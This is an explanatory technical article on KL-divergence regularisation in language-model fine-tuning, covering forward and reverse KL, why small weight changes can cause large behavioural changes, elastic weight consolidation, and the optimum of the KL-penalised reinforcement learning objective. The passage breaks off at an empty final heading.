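# KL regularisation in fine-tuning: keeping a model's outputs, not only its weights, close to the original

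## Output distributions, fine-tuning and the KL divergence

KL regularisation keeps a language model's outputs close to what they were before fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. It adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs move away from the original model's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, measures how far they have moved. Developers have used the technique mostly when training models on human judgements, where optimising for high scores without a limit can produce nonsense text. Researchers also study it as a way to reduce the loss of old abilities. Another way is to limit how far the model's weights move, but a model can stay close to the original by one of these measures and move far from it by the other.

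### From weights to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 774 million weights.

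Given the text so far, the network computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 0.693, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Adding ten to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. To produce text, a program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

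The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

"Output distribution" can refer to the probabilities of the next token at one position or to the probabilities of every possible whole answer. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. A token-level divergence compares next-token distributions, and a sequence-level divergence compares distributions over whole answers. A computer can list a next-token distribution in full, but whole answers are too numerous to list. There are nearly 10¹¹³ possible continuations of even 24 tokens, the length used in some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments.

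### Fine-tuning and its side effects

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further towards a narrower goal. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and the *tuned model* is the one whose weights change.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. For each token of an example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the tuned model gives to that token, so raising the probability from 0.25 to 0.50 lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. The training algorithm calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this over the dataset. The examples stay fixed throughout, and the calculation uses no text generated by the tuned model.

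Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The tuned model generates its own, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Training on text sampled from the model currently being trained is called *on-policy*. The reward can come from a program that checks the answer, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgement. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained GPT-2 against it. They used 5,000 choices to train for a requested style, and people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

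In both methods, the same weights produce the answer to every prompt, and neither the supervised loss nor the reward contains any term for prompts outside the training set. Training on some prompts therefore changes the answers to others. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to navigate streets from written instructions that used compass directions. When the instructions used left and right instead, the original model chose the correct step 80.8% of the time, but after supervised fine-tuning the figure was 1.3%. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised the figure to 91.8%. So the damage depends on the training method as well as the task, and it does not always occur.

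Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities *forgetting*. *Behavioural drift* is a broader term for any change in the output distribution on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect, whether or not a benchmark score falls. Reinforcement learning can also fail in a different way, on the prompts it trains on. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded text that a classifier rated as positive, and they note that pursuing this reward without a constraint would produce incoherent continuations.

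### The KL divergence and its two directions

To limit drift one first has to measure it. For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(P || Q) = Σ_x P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL(P || Q) is the average, weighted by P's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's for each outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit. Someone who receives samples from P, but doesn't know whether they came from P or Q, gains on average KL(P || Q) nats of evidence for P with each sample. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds in favour of P by about 2.7.

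P and Q play different roles in the formula, and a small example shows the consequence. Suppose the reference model answers a question with "yes" at probability 0.50 and with "no" and "unsure" at 0.25 each. Fine-tuning then nearly eliminates "unsure" and moves its probability to "yes".

| Token | Reference | Tuned | ln(reference / tuned) | Averaged under the reference model | Averaged under the tuned model, sign reversed |
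|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0.74 | −0.392 | −0.196 | +0.290 |
| no | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unsure | 0.25 | 0.01 | +3.219 | +0.805 | −0.032 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | **0.609** | **0.258** |

The first sum is the *forward KL*, KL(reference || tuned), which averages over the reference model's outputs. The second is the *reverse KL*, KL(tuned || reference), which averages over the tuned model's outputs. Here the forward KL is more than twice the reverse KL because the tuned model has almost stopped answering "unsure", which the reference model answered a quarter of the time. If the tuned model's probability of "unsure" fell to zero, the forward KL would be infinite, while the reverse KL would rise only to 0.304.

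Swapping the two columns of probabilities also swaps the sizes of the two KL divergences. The tuned model then gives "unsure" a quarter of the time, while the reference model almost never does, so the forward KL is 0.258 and the reverse KL is 0.609. Forward KL is most sensitive to outputs that fine-tuning has removed, and reverse KL to outputs that it has introduced.

Papers use the names "forward" and "reverse" KL inconsistently, so the order of the two arguments is a safer guide than the label. Many authors call a divergence "forward" when the training target comes first, and that target need not be the reference model. Lambert, for instance, shows that the supervised loss equals, up to a constant, a forward KL with the training data's distribution first. Minimising it draws the tuned model towards the data, which may well move it away from the reference model. Others don't name the divergence.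 Ziegler and colleagues write KL(π, ρ), with the tuned model π first, which makes it the reverse KL.

### From nats to changes in probability

A figure in nats does not tell most people how different two models are. Total variation distance is easier to interpret:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x | P(x) − Q(x) |

The total variation equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, where an event is any set of outcomes. In the example above it is ½ (0.24 + 0 + 0.24) = 0.24. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, explains it as a limit on how well any test can distinguish the two distributions from a single sample. If each model is equally likely to have produced a token, someone who sees only that token can name the right model at most 62% of the time, which is 50% plus half the total variation.

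Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P || Q) / 2 )

Total variation is symmetric, so the inequality holds with the KL taken in either direction. In the three-token example, the reverse KL gives a bound of 0.36 and the forward KL gives 0.55, both well above the true total variation of 0.24. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also states the version for a single event. If the event has probability p under one distribution and q under the other, the divergence is at least 2(p − q)². A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore means that no event's probability differs by more than 0.1 between the two distributions.

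Suppose the 0.02 nats is a sequence-level divergence, taken over whole answers to one prompt. Then the chance that the answer has any given property, such as containing a refusal, being in French or running past a hundred words, has changed by at most ten percentage points. A model that refused 90% of the time still refuses at least 80% of the time. The limit is on absolute change, so a rare answer can still become many times more common.

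Because of the square root, the bound also loosens quickly. At 2 nats it reaches 1, which is no restriction, since no probability can change by more than that. For larger divergences, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which always stays below 1. This helps little in practice. Ziegler and colleagues ran one experiment at a target of 8 nats per continuation, where the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is 0.9998. At that divergence, neither bound rules out an almost complete change of behaviour, so any reassurance has to come from experiments.

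### Early uses

The idea of keeping a network's outputs close to the original's is older than large language models. In *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013) wanted to adapt a speech recogniser using small amounts of new data without spoiling it. They added a KL term that kept the adapted network's probabilities for units of speech sound close to the unadapted network's. Adding the term is equivalent to training the network on a blend of the correct label and the unadapted network's output, so it required very little change to the training method. Depending on the task and the amount of data, the adapted systems made 2% to 30% fewer errors, in relative terms, than the unadapted system.

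Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used output matching to reduce forgetting in image classifiers, assuming that the old training data was no longer available. Before training on a new task, they ran the new images through the original network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old labels. During training, they penalised departures from these probabilities. When they taught a scene-recognition network to identify bird species, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on scenes by 8.4 percentage points, while their method lowered it by 3.8. The drop was probably not smaller because bird photographs are a poor sample of scenes. Several ways of measuring the mismatch in outputs worked about equally well. A penalty on the squared change in the weights did worse, and Li and Hoiem suggested that this was because many small changes in weights can add up to a large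 change in outputs.

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the penalty in its reverse form. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on existing melodies, froze a copy, and rewarded the network for following rules of music theory while penalising its divergence from the copy. They reasoned that hand-written rewards are seldom complete, so most of what the network knows should still come from data. They also applied the method to strings that encode drug-like molecules. The dialogue experiments came later, although some later accounts, including Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describe the 2016 paper as work on dialogue. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot on recorded conversations, with rewards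 for signs such as positive sentiment in the human's replies. The chatbot could not try out new replies during training, and the penalty kept it from settling on replies that the recordings gave no evidence for.

Ziegler and colleagues, citing both papers by Jaques, applied the penalty when fine-tuning a pretrained language model on a reward learned from human preferences. They subtracted beta times the reverse KL from the reward, both to encourage varied outputs and to keep the tuned model within the range of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style experiments, where the human judges rated only style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. Most systems for reinforcement learning from human feedback still include such a term as of 2026, according to Lambert's book. In a lecture, he says that recent recipes for training tool-using agents, including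 those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it.

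## Why a small change in weights can be a large change in behaviour

People who fine-tune a model want to preserve its outputs, and they care about the weights only because the weights determine those outputs. Limiting how much the weights change is an unreliable way to prevent harmful changes in the outputs, because some tiny changes in weights alter them drastically. The limit can also block harmless changes, since some large changes in weights leave every output as it was.

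Weight distance usually means either the L2 distance between two models' weights, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, or the L-infinity distance, which is the largest absolute difference in any single weight. Two models can be close by either measure and still behave very differently.

### Different weights, identical outputs

Each hidden unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a fixed non-linear function to it, and passes the result to every unit in the next layer. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. The L2 distance between the old and new weights may still be large. A layer of 400 units can be ordered in about 10⁸⁶⁸ ways, all of which give the same outputs.

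Many networks also allow a continuous version of this. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream. The same holds for any positive factor. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, applied this rescaling to the debate about whether networks generalise better when small weight changes barely affect their loss. They showed that rescaling can make the loss arbitrarily sensitive to the weights without changing any predictions. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the rule for networks that also add a constant, called a bias, to each unit's sum. The bias must be multiplied by the same factor as the incoming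 weights, and each hidden unit can have its own factor.

Language models in the Llama family use gated units instead of ReLUs. A gated unit computes two numbers, each from its own set of incoming weights, applies a nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the two. As with ReLUs, doubling the weights behind the other number and halving the unit's outgoing weights leaves the outputs unchanged.

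These cases show that the distance between two sets of weights does not measure the difference in behaviour. They do not predict what training will do, since ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder units or rescale them a thousandfold. *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko, 2017) argues that, because different weights can encode the same function, the size of the weights does not determine the size of the function.

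### Nearby weights, different outputs

Rescaling also changes how strongly a network reacts to the next step of training. Take a network with one hidden unit, whose only job is to produce the logit of the answer "yes":

logit = v · relu(w · x)

Suppose the input x is 1 and the only other answer, "no", has a logit of 0. With w = 1 and v = 1, the logit of "yes" is 1 and its probability is 0.731. With w = 1000 and v = 0.001, the logit is also 1, and the two networks agree on every other input, although their weights are about 999 apart in L2 distance. Adding 0.01 to v raises the probability of "yes" to 0.733 in the first network and to 0.99998 in the second.

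| Starting weights | Weight changed by 0.01 | New logit | New probability of "yes" | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, v = 1 | v | 1.01 | 0.733 | 0.00001 |
| w = 1, v = 1 | w | 1.01 | 0.733 | 0.00001 |
| w = 1000, v = 0.001 | v | 11 | 0.99998 | 2.4 |
| w = 1000, v = 0.001 | w | 1.00001 | 0.731 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

All four changes have the same size by either norm. In the second network, the change to v makes "yes" almost certain because it is multiplied by the unit's output of 1000. The change to w has no visible effect because v shrinks it by a factor of a thousand. We can therefore infer very little about behaviour from a weight change of 0.01 without also knowing which network moved and in which direction.

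### One weight among billions

Changing a single weight can severely damage a trained large language model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, which means that the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 214.

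For comparison, Yu and colleagues kept that weight and set the 7,000 other largest weights to zero. Average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, to 69.2%, and perplexity rose only to 6.08. Some of those 7,000 weights were larger than the critical one, so this edit moved the model further from the original, in both L2 and L-infinity distance, than zeroing the critical weight did. A limit on either distance that allowed this edit would therefore also have allowed the one that ruined the model.

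The critical weight sits in an early layer and produces one exceptionally large number, which the later layers carry forward almost unchanged. Removing the weight shifts probability to common function words and punctuation. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. After the weight was removed, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

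Setting a weight to zero is a much cruder change than fine-tuning normally makes. When Yu and colleagues moderately enlarged the same weight, accuracy improved very slightly. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the zeroing experiment at the published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. The perplexity of the small model OLMo-1B rose from 13 to 47,951. Zeroing the largest weights in the same type of layer in five other models had no measurable effect, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance.

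Subramanian and colleagues then trained OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions with all but 4,096 of its weights frozen. When the trainable weights were those ranked highest as candidate super weights, accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. When they were chosen at random from the same type of layer, accuracy rose to 64%. This comparison rests on a single run, and it matches the number of weights trained but not how far they moved. Still, it shows that gradient training, not just deliberate damage, can have opposite effects depending on which weights it changes. They attribute the collapse partly to unusually high curvature at the sensitive weights, meaning that the loss curves upwards steeply as those weights move.

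### How the divergence depends on direction

For small changes, a simple formula connects the weights to the KL divergence. Write θ for the reference model's weights, Δ for the change, and p(y) for the probability the reference model gives to output y. The forward KL is then

KL = Σ_y p(y) · [ ln p(y) − ln p_Δ(y) ]

where p_Δ is the output distribution after the change. A Taylor expansion approximates ln p_Δ(y) by its starting value, plus a slope times Δ, plus a curvature term in Δ squared. The starting values cancel.

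The slope term is also zero on average. The derivative of ln p(y) is the derivative of p(y) divided by p(y), and averaging multiplies it by p(y) again, leaving the sum of the derivatives of all the probabilities. That sum is 0 because the probabilities always sum to 1. Another way to see this is that the divergence is smooth, never negative, and zero at Δ = 0, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero.

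Only the curvature term is left:

KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ, with F = Σ_y p(y) · g(y) g(y)ᵀ

Here g(y) is the list of derivatives of ln p(y) with respect to each weight, and F is the Fisher information matrix. F has one row and one column per weight, and measures how much the output distribution changes when each weight or pair of weights changes slightly. For a model that answers many prompts, we average F over the prompts whose answers we want to protect. Forward and reverse KL have the same approximation because they differ only in third-order and higher terms.

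The matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures the sensitivity in that direction. A step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ gives a KL divergence of about ½λs² nats. If the eigenvalue is 10,000, a step of length 0.01 gives 0.5 nats. If it is 0.01, the same step gives 0.0000005 nats, a million times less. To reach 0.5 nats in that second direction, the weights would have to move by 10, if the approximation still held that far out. The rescalings of ReLU units are directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

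An L2 penalty on the weights amounts to replacing F with the same constant in every direction. Dinh and colleagues point out that the weight change equivalent to one unit of behavioural change varies across weight space. *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) derives the same quadratic formula and shows that, when it is built into the training algorithm, the best update divides the ordinary gradient by F, so the weights move less in sensitive directions. This is the natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s for other reasons.

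### Elastic weight consolidation

If the trouble with weight distance is that it ignores sensitivity, an obvious repair is to put the sensitivity back in. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does so. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add this penalty to the loss on the new task:

(λ/2) · Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The θ*_i are the weights after the old task, F_i is the Fisher matrix's diagonal entry for weight i, and λ, no longer an eigenvalue, sets how much the old task matters. "Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compares the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. The paper also justifies the penalty statistically. In this account, the old task's data give a bell-shaped distribution of plausible weights, which is narrower for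 weights that the data determine more precisely.

They tested EWC on a series of tasks made from images of handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Plain training on the second task destroyed performance on the first. An L2 penalty with equal strength on every weight preserved much more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly, while EWC preserved the first and still learned the second. In another experiment, one network learned ten Atari games in turn. Each game added at most 1 point to a total score, with 1 point for human-level play. The total stayed below 1 with plain training, whereas networks with EWC learned to play several games. *Fishers for Free?* (2025), which tests a substitute for the Fisher matrix that takes less compute, likewise reports that scaling each weight's penalty by the weight's importance worked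 significantly better than not scaling it.

These results support the idea that penalising all weights equally is the problem. EWC still isn't equivalent to a penalty on outputs, because it keeps only the diagonal of the matrix and measures it at a single point.

#### What the diagonal leaves out

The diagonal measures how the outputs react when one weight moves alone. If a logit is the sum of n weights and every weight rises by the same small amount, the effects add up, and the true divergence is n times what the diagonal predicts. If half the weights rise and half fall by that amount, the logit doesn't move, yet the diagonal predicts the same divergence as before. Li and Hoiem suspected that the first of these errors explained the weakness of their own weight penalty.

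Developers use the diagonal because the full matrix is too big. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for editing facts in a language model, starts from the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ to limit changes on unrelated text. It edits a single block of about ten million weights. F would have 10¹⁴ entries for that block and take up about 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry, so FisherEdit also uses only the diagonal.

*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses a compromise called K-FAC, which approximates each layer's matrix using two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this needs about 34 million entries instead of 280 trillion. It captures interactions within a layer but not between layers. For models that generate images, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher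 from Diffusion Models* (2025) instead keeps a single dominant direction.

Even the diagonal takes a lot of computation to calculate exactly. The definition averages over the model's possible outputs, and each one needs its own gradient. For a language model like GPT-2, that would mean 50,257 gradients at every token position. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) found that most implementations take shortcuts. Some use only the correct label, and popular software libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so opposite gradients cancel. He compared the variants on a network that learned ten image classes, two at a time. The exact calculation gave a final accuracy of 84.9%, the batch shortcut 83.4%, and training without EWC 69.5%. The exact calculation on only 500 examples gave 84.6%, so he recommends reducing computation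 by using fewer examples. EWC kept most of its benefit with the shortcuts in this test, which suggests that even a crude estimate of sensitivity is much better than none.

#### Leaving the neighbourhood

The other limitation is that EWC measures sensitivity only at the old weights and holds it constant as training moves away from them. In the network with w = 1000 and v = 0.001, its formula predicts that adding 0.01 to v will produce a forward KL of 9.8 nats, about four times the true value of 2.4.

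Underestimating the effect of a weight change is more dangerous. Let w = −0.001 and v = 1000, with x = 1 as before. The ReLU receives a negative number and outputs zero. Very small changes to either weight have no effect, so the Fisher matrix is zero and EWC would not penalise moving either weight. But adding 0.01 to w turns the unit on and raises the logit from 0 to 9. The probability of "yes" goes from 0.5 to 0.9999, a forward KL of 3.8 nats, while the Fisher estimate is zero. The same can happen with a unit that outputs zero on all of the old task's data and so looks unimportant.

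### Comparing the two distances during training

Benjamin and colleagues measured how well weight distance tracks behaviour. They trained a small image classifier and repeatedly recorded its weights and its output probabilities on a fixed set of images. They defined weight distance as the L2 distance between two sets of weights, and function distance as the typical difference between the two sets of output probabilities on the same images. A few hundred images were enough to estimate the function distance to within a few per cent.

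A given movement of the weights changed the outputs much more in early epochs (passes through the training data) than in late ones. For most of training, the outputs tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved further. Measured from the starting point, weight distance and output distance did rise together, though not at a constant rate. In three networks with different random starting weights, the weights started far apart and moved further apart, while the outputs followed nearly the same path through the first stage of learning.

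This is good evidence that weight distance can be misleading in a real training run, but it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning. The network was small and trained from scratch, and the details depended on training settings such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training. The ratio also settled near a constant value once the test error stopped improving. A defender of weight limits could reasonably argue that fine-tuning begins in this stable phase, since it starts from a trained model. But the ratio settled while the network was still training on the same data, and fine-tuning changes the data.

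Benjamin and colleagues also tested whether a penalty on outputs reduces forgetting, using eight shuffled-digit tasks like those Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used. They stored 1,024 old examples with the network's original predictions and penalised changes in those predictions. This preserved performance on the first task better than EWC or simply retraining on the stored examples. It did not beat Synaptic Intelligence, another weight penalty, which estimates each weight's importance from how much it contributed to reducing the loss. A good estimate of importance can therefore make a weight penalty competitive with an output penalty, at least on small problems.

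### Spillover from fine-tuning

Recent theoretical work tries to explain why training on a handful of examples can change a large model's answers to unrelated questions, even though the model has weights to spare. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues mention a case, reported by other researchers, in which training a model to use archaic bird names made it adopt a nineteenth-century persona on questions that had nothing to do with birds. They call such effects spillover and argue that the direction in which the weights move explains these effects better than how far they move.

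A linear model with two weights illustrates the mechanism. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Fine-tuning should raise the output by 1 on (1, 0) and leave the output on (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. Gradient descent on (1, 0) raises only the first weight, by 1, which also raises the output on (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. Raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 0.75 would avoid this side effect, but that change has a length of 1.25, compared with 1 for the change made by gradient descent. A penalty on weight distance would therefore be smaller for the change that has the side effect.

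Awasthi and colleagues prove a general version for models fine-tuned by gradient descent on a few examples with a squared-error loss. Each training step moves the weights along directions that affect the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. If all of those directions also affect the outputs on another set of inputs, with a strength of at least γ, then the average squared change in those outputs is at least proportional to γ² times the squared change on the fine-tuning examples. One condition of the theorem is that the weights stay close to where they started, so the change it guarantees on the other inputs comes from a small change in weights.

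It also explains why pulling the weights back towards their old values helps so little. The pull acts along the line from the current weights to the old ones, which is the sum of the earlier training steps, so it shortens the movement without changing its direction. A penalty on changes to the outputs for other inputs adds gradients from those inputs, which can change the direction, as with the longer change in the two-weight example.

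The experiments used small models and artificial data. One model had a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text. Awasthi and colleagues trained it on two groups of inputs, changed the labels of a few examples from the first group, fine-tuned on those, and measured the resulting change, or spillover, on the second group. The average squared change was 0.006 when the groups shared no directions and 0.149 when they shared all of them. An L2 penalty on distance from the original weights substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover stayed large where the overlap was large. Spillover also grew when they made the second group more spread out, and so more distant from the fine-tuning examples. This is less surprising given that larger inputs magnify the effect of any change in the weights.

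This setting differs from the fine-tuning of a real language model, which trains on log-probabilities rather than squared error. The guarantee also depends on the least sensitive of the fine-tuning directions, so it weakens as the number of examples grows. And because the bound is proportional to the size of the intended change, a strong enough weight penalty will reduce spillover by preventing the model from learning what it was supposed to learn. Awasthi and colleagues call for tests on real language models before anyone accepts spillover as the explanation for cases like the archaic birds.

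### Whether a small enough step is always safe

A neural network's outputs vary continuously with its weights, so any small enough change in the weights will keep the outputs within a chosen tolerance, at least on a given finite set of inputs. Someone who wants to limit behavioural drift could therefore set a small enough limit on how far the weights move.

This is correct, but the most sensitive direction sets the limit for all the others. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 nats, which keeps every event's probability within 0.1 of its old value. With the eigenvalues from before, the safe distance is 0.002 in the direction with eigenvalue 10,000 and 2 in the direction with eigenvalue 0.01. A single limit that is safe in both directions can be at most 0.002. In the insensitive direction, that is a thousand times tighter than necessary and allows a change of only 0.00000002 nats. Kirkpatrick and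 colleagues' equal penalty had a milder version of this effect, protecting the first task but leaving the network little room to learn the second.

How far the weights can move without a large change in behaviour depends on the model and the inputs. The rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues rules out a universal safe distance, because for a ReLU network with any safe distance, there is another network with identical outputs and a far smaller safe distance. The change in behaviour is also hard to calculate exactly from the weights alone. Rannen Triki and colleagues proved that computing the exact size of a network's function from its weights is NP-hard for ReLU networks with four or more layers, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The difference between two such networks is itself a network of the same kind, so the distance between their functions is no easier to compute.

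The difference between two networks' outputs is comparatively easy to estimate by running both on a sample of inputs and averaging the differences. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. A limit on the change in weights still has one practical advantage, which is that it needs no inputs. But choosing the right limit requires knowing how the outputs respond to changes in the weights, and anyone who has run both models to find out can penalise the difference in outputs directly.

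## How a divergence penalty holds a model near its starting behaviour

In supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty, the algorithm minimises

loss = task loss + β · KL(reference || tuned)

In reinforcement learning, it maximises

objective = average reward − β · KL(tuned || reference)

The penalty coefficient β sets how much each nat of divergence adds to the loss or subtracts from the reward. At β = 0.1, a change in behaviour that adds 2 nats improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.2. Either direction of KL can be used with either objective, but developers rarely use forward KL in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that this is because forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, while the training samples come from the tuned model.

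When the supervised penalty applies to the same inputs as the task loss, the output distribution that minimises their combined loss is a weighted average of the correct label and the reference model's probabilities, with weights 1 and β. Yu and colleagues used this average for speech recognition. Suppose the reference model gives "yes", "no" and "unsure" probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the correct label is "unsure". Training without a penalty pushes the probability of "unsure" towards 1. With β = 1, the optimal probability of "unsure" is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625, and "yes" and "no" fall to 0.25 and 0.125.

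### One training step

In a reinforcement learning step, the tuned model first generates an answer. The tuned and reference models then each process the prompt and answer in a forward pass, a single run of the network that covers every position at once. This gives the probability that each model assigned to each token of the answer. Lambert's *Regularization* includes code for this comparison. Summing ln(tuned probability) − ln(reference probability) over the tokens gives the log ratio for the whole answer. If the tuned model gives an answer a probability of 0.36 and the reference model gives it 0.18, the log ratio is ln 2, or 0.69. The average log ratio over many sampled answers estimates the reverse KL.

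In the supervised version, both models process the training text, and the program can compare their full next-token distributions at each position.

Keeping a second model in memory takes a lot of space, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it unnecessary. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter made of pairs of thin matrices. The network adds the product of each pair to one of its weight matrices. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so the same network can also serve as the reference model. The *disable_adapter* function in PyTorch's library for fine-tuning language models does this temporarily.

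At the first step the two models are identical, so every log ratio is zero and the penalty has no effect. Once they differ, the penalty pushes back. Liu and colleagues show that the gradient of the reverse KL is the average, over sampled answers, of the log ratio times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. The ordinary reinforcement learning gradient has the same form, with the reward in place of the log ratio. The two therefore combine into one penalised reward for each answer:

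r(y) − β · ln( tuned(y) / reference(y) )

Suppose an answer with a reward of 1 has become 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model. Its log ratio is about 3, so at β = 0.1 its penalised reward is about 0.7. An answer that has become less probable gets a bonus instead.

### The optimum

The reinforcement learning objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, write p(y) for the tuned model's probability of answer y, p_ref(y) for the reference model's, and r(y) for the reward. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

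objective = −β · Σ_y p(y) · ln( p(y) / [ p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The terms in square brackets do not sum to 1, so divide each by their total, Z:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

objective = β · ln Z − β · KL(p || p*)

Z depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β, so training can change only the last term. That term is zero when p equals p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the only optimal distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to prove the result.

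Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and that C earns a reward of 1 while A and B earn 0. The factor exp(1/β) for C is 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and 22,026 at β = 0.1.

| β | A | B | C | Reverse KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
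| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.996 | 4.56 |

The outcome is very sensitive to β because β appears in an exponential. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the combined share of A and B from 40% of answers to less than 0.5%. A and B earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 70 to 29.

At the optimum, every answer has the same penalised reward. At β = 0.2, this is 1 − 0.2 · ln(0.60/0.01) ≈ 0.18 for C and 0 − 0.2 · ln(0.28/0.70) ≈ 0.18 for A. Shifting probability from one answer to another therefore cannot improve the objective.

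An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward, because giving it any probability would make the reverse KL infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also proves that, with finite rewards and β above zero, every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability, however small.

The formula gives the best of all possible distributions. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and training may stop before reaching it.

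### A price or a limit

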